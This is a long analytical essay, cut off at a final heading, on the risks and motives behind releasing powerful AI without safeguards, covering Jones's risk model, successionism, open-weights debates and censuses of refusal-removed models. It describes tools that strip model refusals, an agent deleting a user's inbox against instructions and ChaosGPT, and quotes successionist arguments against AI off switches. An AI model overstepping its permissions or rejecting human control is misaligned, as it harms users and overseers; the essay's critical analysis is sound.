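The economist Charles Jones worked out how much risk a society should accept if it counts everyone equally. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, first supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's average consumption. If AI has a 1% chance of ending the world each year, running it for another year costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings 10%, so society should run it. If the chance is 2%, the cost is 12%, and society should switch the AI off at once. (Jones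 made up both risk figures as illustrations.)

As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra consumption, so at some point the 1% risk is no longer worth taking. That point depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same benefit, and society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how good wealth can make life, and society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4%.

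In a second version of the model, all the risk comes at once, when society first uses the AI. These are the highest risks that Jones finds worth taking:

| How quickly extra wealth loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, and lifespans double | Unlimited wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

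Unless γ is close to 1, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the limit. Longer lives raise it a lot, because extra years, unlike extra money, are the same kind of thing as the years people could lose.

Jones also found that caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit on acceptable risk. With unlimited wealth and γ at 2, a society that discounts the future less should lower its limit from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the limit rises to 91%, because many future people would live longer too. The increase is partly due to population growth, and in a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones gets 50%. So people who care about future generations will disagree about how much risk to accept if they disagree about what AGI would do for those generations.

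Jones's *The AI Dilemma* leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include that option and later corrected an error in the code. In the corrected model, society should sometimes pause before using the AI.

The model implies that wealthy AI founders should be among the most cautious people in the world, because they already live well and have more to lose. If γ is 2, an average American should accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.7% for 10% growth, but someone who consumes ten times as much should accept only about 0.15%. Yet Jones suspects that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024). They may simply be unusual people. They could also gain much more than 10% from a release, and they could win glory and influence, which Bostrom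 lists among the private reasons to hurry.

### The same values, a different probability

Applying any of these limits requires an estimate of *p*, and the estimates differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

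Two people who accept Jones's limit of 4.9% can still make opposite choices if they estimate the risk differently. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% would release the AGI, while someone who thinks it's 20% would refuse, even if they agree completely about money, death and what we owe to other people.

Arguing with the optimist about values wouldn't help much either. Their 0.1% estimate is below every limit in the table, so they should go ahead under any of them. Of the values considered here, only a very heavy weight on future generations would make them hesitate. Values do matter for the pessimist, whose 20% estimate is below some of the limits and well above others. The promise of a much longer life might persuade them to go ahead.

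Low risk estimates don't fully explain why companies keep building powerful AI, though. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the risk at 10% to 25%, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Both companies have kept building, probably partly because of competition. Amodei's figure is for AI development in general, so he could consistently believe that Anthropic's own releases add little to the risk.

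### Deciding for everybody else

So far the decider has asked only whether the risk is worth taking, not whether they have any right to take it for other people.

Häggström imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Unlike the driver, an AI company that releases a dangerous model puts billions of people at risk without asking them.

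Häggström doesn't want to give every affected person a veto, since that would rule out almost any project that affects many people. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. *Full speed ahead!* (2026), his reply to Bostrom, suggests consent from a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. It also criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and for assuming that people mainly want more years of good life. Häggström guesses that most people would think it mad to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000.

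The best answer to Häggström is that people also die while AGI is delayed. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and nobody asked them whether they would rather accept the risks of AGI. If a worldwide vote took two years to arrange, about 124 million people would die in the meantime.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on AGI saving those people soon. Bostrom concedes that new treatments must go through long clinical trials, at least when the AI behind them falls short of full AGI. Many people also think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. And the deaths give the public a reason to agree to a launch, but that doesn't give a company the right to launch without agreement. Someone persuaded by Bostrom's numbers could accept Häggström's condition and campaign for a yes vote.

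Bostrom is more cautious than the 97% suggests. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a critic that he wouldn't endorse the paper's focus on people alive today as the correct view, all things considered. He advises building AGI quickly, then pausing before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system to test. In seven of his eight scenarios, the best pause for an AGI with an initial risk of 20% is between about four and sixteen months. That would be long enough to put safeguards in place, but probably too short to hold Häggström's vote.

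## Which beliefs lead people to want powerful AI without restrictions?

Someone who only weighs gains against losses will keep any safeguard whose drawbacks are small enough. Other people object to safeguards on principle, or think that keeping them makes no difference. At least five different beliefs lead people to these views, and they support different kinds of release.

| Belief | What it supports | Who would control the AI |
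|---|---|---|
| People should control their own software | A model that refuses nothing | Each user |
| A few companies shouldn't hold all the power | Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Faster progress is better | Quick release with few legal limits | Whoever builds it |
| AI may rightly replace humanity | AI free of human control | The AI |
| Someone else will build it anyway | Whatever a rival is about to do | Whoever gets there first |

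### Freedom for the user

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford gave four reasons for publishing open-weight models altered to stop refusing requests. First, developers had trained many open models on ChatGPT's answers, so the models had learned OpenAI's view of what is acceptable, which Hartford thought American and politically progressive. He wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have a model of their own. Second, he complained that refusals block legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. Third, he thought a program should do what the owner of the computer wants, as a toaster does. Fourth, he argued that a developer who wants to give a model different values has to start from one with no refusals built in.

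Hartford didn't object to refusals everywhere. He called it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions.

Philipp Weidmann wrote Heretic, a program that automatically removes refusals from open-weight models. His reasons are more political. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), he objects that the big AI companies, a "very small set of entities", decide what is acceptable, and he finds this intellectually stifling. He compares AI to a search engine and says criminals use it because it is a tool. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever. Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available even if hosting sites take down the models people make with it.

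These are good arguments for letting adults use today's weaker models as they like. Models do refuse harmless requests, and a novelist shouldn't need a company's permission to write about murder. But Hartford's point about culture supports letting people choose their safeguards, not removing them all. Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them want their model to help a stranger start a plague. Hartford hopes people will add their own values to a model that doesn't refuse anything, but anyone planning harm would skip that step.

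The comparison with tools also gets weaker as AI gets stronger. Hartford tells his readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter. This reasoning works when the damage is limited and a court can punish whoever caused it. Someone who used an AGI to start a pandemic could never make up for the harm. Most countries already ban people from owning nerve gas, even though they allow lighters. Unlike a knife, an AGI could also plan an attack and carry out much of it. Even current models can do more than a search engine. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research consortium NCITE, told NPR that some altered models cheerfully encourage a user who wants to build a bomb.

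Hartford was writing about models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, which are very weak by 2026 standards. We can't infer from his essay that he would publish an AGI the same way.

### Fear of concentrated power

Many people who have no interest in removing refusals share Weidmann's worry about power. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) warned of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on digital services they can't inspect, adapt or control.

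This became an industry campaign in July 2026. US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open-weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and more than 270 by August 3, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

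The signatories argue that open weights spread the economic benefits of AI and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. They also argue that open weights make AI safer. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure, and outsiders may be unable to see when one goes wrong. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength to detect and rehearse attacks. When more people can examine a model, they find and fix more of its flaws, as happened with open-source software.

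The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and they don't ask for models without safeguards. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for most software but poor for an AGI, because if the harm is a catastrophe, protections added after it has been demonstrated come too late.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In a reply the company published three days after the letter, Dario Amodei wrote that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since most of those likely to misuse the models aren't legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control.

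Amodei disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defending a population against that virus would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei is probably right that the answer varies from one field to another. A programmer who finds a flaw in a web browser can send a fix to most users within days, but nobody can immunize most people that quickly. So the record of open-source software is some evidence about cyberattacks but almost none about pandemics. Testing won't completely settle the matter either, because it can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how fast hospitals and vaccine factories would respond.

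*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that developers should release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced enough, whatever their ideology or commercial interests. An AGI would probably fail this test at first, because users can remove the safeguards from any current open-weight model.

The worry about power is stronger for an AGI. A company or government with the only AGI might gain a lead that nobody could reverse, and voters would have no say in it. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will use AI to gain such a lead, perhaps by training a model in secret.

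But anyone who downloaded an AGI's published weights would still need the machines to run it. Suppose one copy needs 64 specialised chips, roughly as many as Kimi K3 needs. A university with 64 chips could run one copy, while a company with a million could run more than 15,000. The company would still be far more powerful, and the authoritarian government would have the model too. Competing suppliers, outside inspectors and guaranteed public access through a company's servers would also limit any one company's power, and someone could still switch the system off.

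### Faith in progress

Effective accelerationism ("e/acc") is a movement whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most restraints on it. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded it in 2022, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company.

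The more ordinary argument for acceleration is that technology has made people far richer and healthier, though every big advance frightened some people. Jasmine Sun, a writer who reports on the beliefs of people in the AI industry, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that accelerationists think people who want to slow AI down would have stopped the Industrial Revolution and left us all working as peasants. Accelerationists call such people "doomers", which has become a serious insult among Silicon Valley investors and start-up founders, though less so in the AI labs.

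This is a reasonable argument against panicking over each new technology, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. People usually survived the failures of earlier technologies and learned from them. When steam boilers exploded, engineers worked out how to build safer ones. If an AGI escaped human control, there might be no second attempt. The historical record is also bound to look reassuring, because people can only look back on a history in which no technology killed everyone.

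Wanting faster progress also doesn't require anyone to give up safeguards. A company could build an AGI as fast as it can and still monitor how people use it. Most accelerationists object to governments forcing companies to be careful, so they support letting the developer decide when to launch and what protections to include. Such a release might be very unsafe, but it could still have restrictions. Sun points out that unaligned models (those that don't reliably do what people intend) are very hard to sell, so an accelerationist with customers has a commercial reason to keep some safeguards.

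Verdon also calls e/acc a "meta-religion" based on faith that the universe tends towards more intelligent systems, and has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". On this view, we should help bring about more intelligent systems, even at humanity's expense.

A tendency in nature does not seem to create a duty to speed it up. Everyone ages, for example, but nobody thinks we should age faster. If the universe is heading towards greater intelligence, delaying AGI by 20 years to make it safer would hardly matter on a cosmic timescale. Andreessen and Tan may well like the movement for its optimism and its dislike of regulation without accepting this argument.

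### AI as humanity's successor

Some people go further and think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to take humanity's place. This view is called successionism.

Its best-known supporter may be Google's co-founder Larry Page, although the accounts of his views are second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in a book that, at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page also accused Musk of "speciesism" for siding with humans, according to Vox. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in his field, described his own views to the Wall Street Journal, which Landymore quotes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Sutton compared creating AI to having a child, and asked whether any parent would want a button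 to turn the child off. He thought it would be "OK" for something better to replace humans if they really were holding the universe back.

In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised a symposium in New York about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have experiences far better than any of ours. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it was all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

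Not everyone who attended agreed. Former congressman Brad Carson, one of the speakers, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for people. Others hoped to merge with AI, which would keep some version of humanity going.

Successionists have a serious argument. Most of us think pain matters because of how it feels to whoever is in pain, whatever their species. If an AI could suffer or be happy, its interests would matter too, and ignoring them because it runs on silicon would be prejudice. If its life could be much richer than any human's, it might even matter more.

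We could accept all of this and still reject replacement. If AIs deserve moral consideration, we should treat them well and perhaps share the world with them, but it doesn't follow that they may kill eight billion people who want to go on living. Similarly, a family with wonderful children may not evict its neighbours to make room for more.

Successionists also have their own reasons to be careful, because nobody knows whether a given AI would be conscious. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* lists conditions for accepting AI as a successor, including consciousness, distinct individuals and an interest in art and science. An AGI could be highly capable and have none of these, and if it replaced humanity, the flame Faggella wants to preserve would go out. Someone who wants a worthy successor should therefore want researchers to examine each candidate closely before anyone gives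 up the ability to stop it.

Sutton's comparison with children also supports caution. Parents restrain small children for years, even though they don't install an off switch, and the police still intervene when an adult turns violent. Unlike a child, an AI could also make thousands of copies of itself.

Successionism would justify setting an AGI running with no human approval and no off switch, but it gives little support to the other kinds of unrestricted release. A model that does whatever any user asks is nearly the opposite of an independent successor. Hartford wants his computer to do what he tells it, and the signatories of the open-weights letter want customers to have more control over the models they use. Sutton, by contrast, questions whether we should want to control AI at all. Most people who want fewer refusals or open weights therefore have no reason to welcome an AI that nobody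 controls, and many would have strong reasons to fear it.

### "Someone else will build it"

The last of the five beliefs is that somebody will build or release an unrestricted AGI no matter what any one person does. People can believe this whether or not they think an unrestricted AGI would be good.

Sun found this attitude widespread when she interviewed researchers at frontier labs. A researcher at Anthropic might be very worried about the technology, but reason that if Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI, Google and xAI would carry on. By staying, the researcher can at least try to make the result safer, and can earn a share of the profits.

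The argument that a rival is about to do the same thing anyway is partly right, because a person is mainly responsible for the difference they make, and that difference may be small. But even a small increase in the risk of an enormous harm can mean a huge number of expected deaths. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and there is a 90% chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous one that would fail in the same way. Releasing the first model raises the overall risk from 4.5% to 5%. With eight billion people alive, that increase amounts to 40 million expected deaths.

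Holding back is useful even if a rival would go ahead later. If the rival is six months behind, researchers have six more months to find a fault in the model, and governments have six more months to stop the rival. The rival may also be less certain to go ahead than it appears, because each company may be pointing to the others as proof that AGI is inevitable.

The belief also justifies much less than people use it to justify. A researcher who joins a lab to make AGI safer has a reason to insist on safeguards. That goal would justify removing them only if they made the lab lose to a worse competitor, and the researcher should be able to defend that specific claim.

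### How common these beliefs are in the labs

Sun gives the most useful account of how often researchers hold each belief. She spoke off the record with researchers at frontier labs, for about an hour each, and asked for their general views on AI. Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, says they spoke on June 4, 2026.

The most common motive Sun heard was optimism. Many researchers accept that AI will do damage, and estimates of around a 10% chance that it kills everybody are not unusual. But they expect that if it goes well, it will cure diseases, make goods much cheaper and free people from work they dislike. Sun also often heard the belief that powerful AI is inevitable, and the wish to own part of the AI industry before human labour loses its value.

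Sun calls the views of a smaller group "successionist-lite". One man at a conference told her he worried less about what happens to humans after AGI than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge. Another influential person said he was more interested in what AIs will do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to people next year. She considers such views niche and doesn't think they are common in the AI labs.

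Others who have looked into successionism agree. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that the Wall Street Journal essay that quoted Sutton called it a "niche position" with some influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told the newspaper that successionism's supporters are few but hold positions of great influence.

Sun published no counts, and some of the researchers were her friends or acquaintances, so her ranking is an informed impression. People may have been franker with her than they would be in a survey, since she promised not to name them. Some may have been showing off. When Qureshi suggested that the talk of AI taking over was just posturing, Sun agreed that there is a lot of exaggeration, but said such jokes let people express things they can't say seriously.

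It is easy to sound relaxed about human extinction in casual conversation. Even someone who sincerely doesn't care whether humans stay in control may be unwilling to end that control. We don't know how many of these people would switch off the monitoring on an AGI if they had the chance.

### Did Gladstone AI have evidence?

Gladstone AI, a company that advised the US State Department, made the well-known claim that significant parts of the AI community want AGI deployed with "effectively no safeguards". How the company reached this conclusion matters because the work was government-funded and, if the claim is true, an unrestricted release would have many supporters.

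Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) write that "significant subsets" of the AI community hold a form of open-source ideology that favours AGI without safeguards for the sake of technological progress "at any cost". They also write that a "small but important contingent" of researchers want AGI to replace humans. Both claims appear in the FAQ annex of *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, a report that Gladstone submitted in November 2023. Harris and colleagues were responding to Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, who had said that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards. They also replied that the labs were already training models on open-ended goals.

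They gave no survey, number, citation or named person as evidence for either statement in that passage. They spoke to people in the industry for other parts of the report, so they may have heard such views privately. Their better-known action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), drew on conversations with more than 200 people from governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and frontier labs, as well as security and computing experts. That list doesn't include open-source developers, the group whose ideology the earlier report described. In the plan's executive summary, they don't repeat the claim and mainly blame competition between labs.

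In *On the Gladstone Report*, a review of Gladstone's 2024 plan, Mowshowitz mostly agreed with the plan's account of the dangers but found its case too thin to persuade an informed sceptic.

Some public statements support a weaker version of the claim. Aguirre (2025) notes in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* that Mark Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that Meta would build AGI and "open source" it, and that representatives of DeepSeek announced a similar plan a year later. Aguirre argues that any guardrails would practically be lost once an AGI was widely available. If that's right, some influential people have wanted a release that would leave effectively no safeguards.

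But wanting open weights is different from wanting no safeguards. Zuckerberg could favour open weights while regretting the loss of safeguards, or while believing that an open AGI would be safe. Gladstone describes a likely effect of open release as its supporters' goal. Hartford thinks public chatbots should refuse dangerous requests, though he might seem an obvious example of the ideology.

The evidence is better for Gladstone's more shocking statement. Sutton's remarks, the symposium and Sun's conversations all suggest that a small number of researchers, some of them influential, would accept AI replacing humanity. There is much less evidence that a significant part of the AI community wants AGI with no safeguards.

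### Beliefs and convenient beliefs

People may also adopt a belief because it suits a decision they have already made. The companies behind the open-weights letter have obvious interests. The State of AI points out that Nvidia will sell more chips if thousands of organisations run their own models than if they all rent from five suppliers, and that Microsoft hosts both open and closed models. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation also signed, though they are nonprofits with no commercial stake. OpenAI and Google gave up very little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit signatories to publish their best models.

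Anthropic's position also suits its business, because the company sells access to closed models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) observed that Amodei's reply subtly undermined the letter while rejecting a ban. Amodei insists that he has never aimed to protect American AI companies from competition. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but a company's support for a policy it would profit from is weak evidence of its convictions.

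We learn more from a belief when its holder risks or gives up money to act on it. Sun gives the example of DeepMind, which at first had no product or business plan and could hardly find an investor. Luke Nosek, of the investment firm Founders Fund, backed it with millions of dollars because he believed AGI was possible, while his colleague Peter Thiel and others thought the idea was crazy. Sun also says Amodei's beliefs led Anthropic to give up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese companies. She argues that so few people can build frontier AI that the personal convictions of one or two of them can settle very large decisions.

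The belief that AGI is inevitable deserves the most suspicion, because it lets people keep well-paid jobs that they consider dangerous. They may still hold it sincerely. One test is to ask a researcher what they would do if every rival stopped, and what evidence would convince them that the rivals had stopped. Someone who works on AGI only because others do should have an answer ready, and should be pleased by any sign of an agreement to slow down.

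Beliefs can also affect a release decision long before it is made, by influencing who works at the lab. A friend of Sun's who is a doctoral student at Berkeley said that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to join AI labs. Sun thinks many young people join the labs because they have heard that anyone without a stake in AI will be left behind permanently. She also worries that calling caution "doomerish" discourages them from working on safety. A lab that recruited mainly people who find caution embarrassing would have fewer employees willing to object to a dangerous launch, even if none of them wanted an AGI without safeguards.

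## What have individuals done with the models they can already modify?

Hartford and Weidmann, who argue for AI that refuses nothing, have also helped to make it, as have the owners of about a thousand other accounts. Their safety-removed models (altered copies of open-weight models that no longer refuse harmful requests) are far weaker than an AGI. But nobody needs permission from a board, an investor or a regulator to publish one, so these models show what private individuals do when the decision is entirely theirs.

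### Who makes safety-removed models

The most detailed census is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company searched the largest public site for sharing models, using terms in English, Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 known prolific accounts had posted. It found 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as false matches. The rest included 3,471 original safety-removed models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. The totals are approximate because no person checked GPT-5's sorting, and they exclude models that were posted on other sites or kept private.

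At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of them published only one model. Just 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, an average of about 49 each.

Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and some of the people behind them may hardly be choosing which models to copy. One account belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, 364 of them safety-removed. Another takes requests from the public and automates much of the work. The third seems to have deliberately selected safety-removed models by searching for telltale words in their descriptions. That account has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models still circulate.

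### What happened when the work became easy

Removing a model's refusals took specialist knowledge until November 2025, when Weidmann's program automated the job. People published about 89 new models with their safeguards removed each month in the 22 months before the program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards.

The number of people publishing such models also grew. About 640 accounts had published one before the program came out, and at least 1,055 had by early March. Newcomers rose from roughly 29 a month to 92. About half of the program's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of the people who retrained models by older methods.

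The natural explanation is that many people were already willing and lacked only an easy way to act. It's hard to believe that hundreds of people happened to change their minds about AI safety in the same winter.

But the program can't explain the whole increase. It accounted for about 54% of new models in early 2026. If that share held throughout, people were making about 155 models a month without it, well above the earlier 89. Some of these may have been made with the program but not labeled, since 21% of all the originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them. Developers were also releasing better open models, which gave people new models to alter. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that earlier bursts of activity seemed to follow major releases, and that growth slowed when there were fewer of them. Publicity may also have attracted curious people, and some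 people who had altered models privately for years may have only now published one.

When modifying a model is easy, it also attracts people who don't care much about doing it. Someone who ran a program one evening has shown far less commitment than someone who spent weeks learning to alter a model. A small obstacle, such as a fee or a modest legal risk, might put off many of the newcomers.

The number of applications built on these models grew similarly, but earlier. According to 10a Labs, developers published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before Weidmann's program existed and coincided with improvements in the software for installing models. So the supply of models probably mattered less than how easy they were to use.

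### Why the counts differ

Two earlier studies counted different things and reached much higher totals than 3,471, even though they stopped counting sooner. Sokhansanj found 8,608 models, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598.

| Study | Counted up to | What it included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed, with copies counted separately | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
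| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Models whose names, tags or descriptions matched a list of terms, including copies | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including copies and models that never had any | 11,598 |

Of the models that Lin and colleagues found, 8,647 were compressed copies. Without them, the total falls to about 2,950, which still includes models that nobody had altered to remove refusals. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is an ordinary model that its French developer released without safeguards, and people had downloaded it almost 20 million times. Its release was a company's decision, so it is little evidence of what individuals have done. Sokhansanj's total probably includes some storytelling models that refuse as much as any other, because the search terms included "roleplay".

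Many altered models still have some safeguards. Sokhansanj gave dangerous requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. On average, the altered models complied with 74% of the requests and the ordinary ones with 19%. But one altered model complied with only 35%, while the ordinary model that complied most often did so with 41%. A person can publish a model as "uncensored" without having made it much more dangerous.

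### What people use them for

10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend a model with its safeguards removed. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. The company classed 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers intended them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75% ambiguous because people could use them for good or harmful purposes.

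Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Two security professionals reviewed 229 projects and judged 14 malicious, about 6%. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling with sexual or otherwise offensive content, and one imitates Hitler. The two studies searched at different times and defined "malicious" differently, and 10a Labs used an AI model to classify projects. The true share of malicious projects could easily be well under a quarter. Most of the projects also appear to have few users, since they had received 11,600 "stars" (a kind of bookmark) in total, about seven each.

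Criminals use these models. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 posts about them, some advertising services and others teaching people to build their own. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. It also mentions legitimate uses, such as police simulating possible terrorist attacks.

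The resulting damage is harder to measure, because people run these models on their own computers, where nobody keeps a record. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. But this count covers AI tools of every kind, and ordinary models would often help a would-be terrorist too. The organisation tested 27 models, nearly all with their safeguards in place, and they fully refused only 57% of harmful requests. The two models in the test that had their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100%.

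### Companies that sell models without refusals

Some people have built businesses on models without safeguards. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that run on such models. Of these, 37 offer role-play with sexual or other adult content, and ten offer hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. At least 183 people said in its discussion forum that they had paid.

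Larger companies have also taken part. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, many of them mainstream, paid Hartford to produce an altered model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Other people then made 73 copies of it, adding to the supply of free altered models.

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, advertises AI that "doesn't say no". In September 2026 it began selling an altered version of GLM-5.3, a large model Z.ai had released the month before, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Its co-founder says defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them. This is a reasonable argument, and some cybersecurity firms told reporters they find such tools useful. But SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* notes that the company doesn't yet have robust identity checks, so it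 can't reliably tell a defender from an attacker.

A seller like this spares its customers the cost of the machines, one of the main barriers for individuals who want a model as large as GLM-5.3. But unlike someone who publishes the weights, it can cut a customer off.

Abliteration sells models with refusals removed, but it too has kept some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or text about self-harm. The company may be acting on conscience, or it may fear prosecution and bad publicity.

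### People who let agents run with few limits

Other people leave a model's refusals in place but give up their own control over what it does. The most notorious case is ChaosGPT, an agent that an anonymous person set up in April 2023 with the goal of destroying humanity. The person used Auto-GPT, a free program that turned OpenAI's models into agents, and let it run without approving each step. ChaosGPT looked up nuclear weapons on the web, tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused, and posted threats on Twitter, but nothing came of it.

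ChaosGPT shows that someone will deliberately give an AI a catastrophic goal, at least when the AI has no hope of achieving it. Whoever set it up may have meant it as a joke or a warning, so it doesn't show that they would give the same goal to an AI that could achieve it. But a prankster might give a much stronger agent such a goal before realising that the agent could do serious harm.

By 2026 people were giving agents wide permissions for the more ordinary reason that it saves time. OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, lets an AI model manage someone's email, calendar, files and messages, and keep working while they sleep. By early February 2026, more than 100,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Later that month Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote that her agent had started deleting her inbox even though she had told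 it to ask before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Many people give an agent full access to their email, even though they would bear nearly all of the loss if something went wrong. They probably think the risk is small, or don't think about it at all. Making people bear the losses from their decisions would therefore not be enough to make them careful with an AGI; they would also need to know what it could do.

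### How many people could have done it?

A thousand producers are a tiny share of the people who use open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open language models between November 2023 and March 2026. The 8,608 models Sokhansanj counted had 43.1 million downloads, about 1.4% of that total. One popular ordinary model had nearly as many, at 38.4 million. The 8,608 models made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models of all kinds on the site.

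In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, Weidmann puts the totals for his program at more than 3,500 models and 13 million downloads. 10a Labs counted only about 800 original models made with the program by early March. Weidmann's model count is a little later and may include copies, which could explain most of the difference.

Download counts are a poor measure of the number of users, because one person may download a model again for each new machine. The public figures are also less precise than the site's internal records, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). But even if the average user of open models had downloaded them 1,000 times, which is surely too many, three billion downloads would mean three million users, and the 1,055 producers would be about one in 2,800 of them.

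Most of these users could probably have removed a model's safeguards once the program was available. Financial Times journalists used it on one of Meta's models and finished in less than ten minutes, without special hardware.

The other 2,799 are not necessarily unwilling. Some have altered models without publishing them, and many others have no reason to make one because someone else has already published the model they want. Downloading a model with its safeguards removed shows some willingness to use AI without refusals, and many more people download these models than produce them. Most users have probably never considered the question.

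The number of producers could also overstate how many people are willing to do something dangerous. One person may own several accounts. Some producers may be researchers studying safeguards, and many others have altered small models that could do little harm. 10a Labs found that 41% of the models in its census had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop.

Most users of open models don't publish versions with the safeguards removed, but a small minority reliably does. Whether that minority is enough to cause a disaster depends on how many people it would take.

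### Would they do the same with an AGI?

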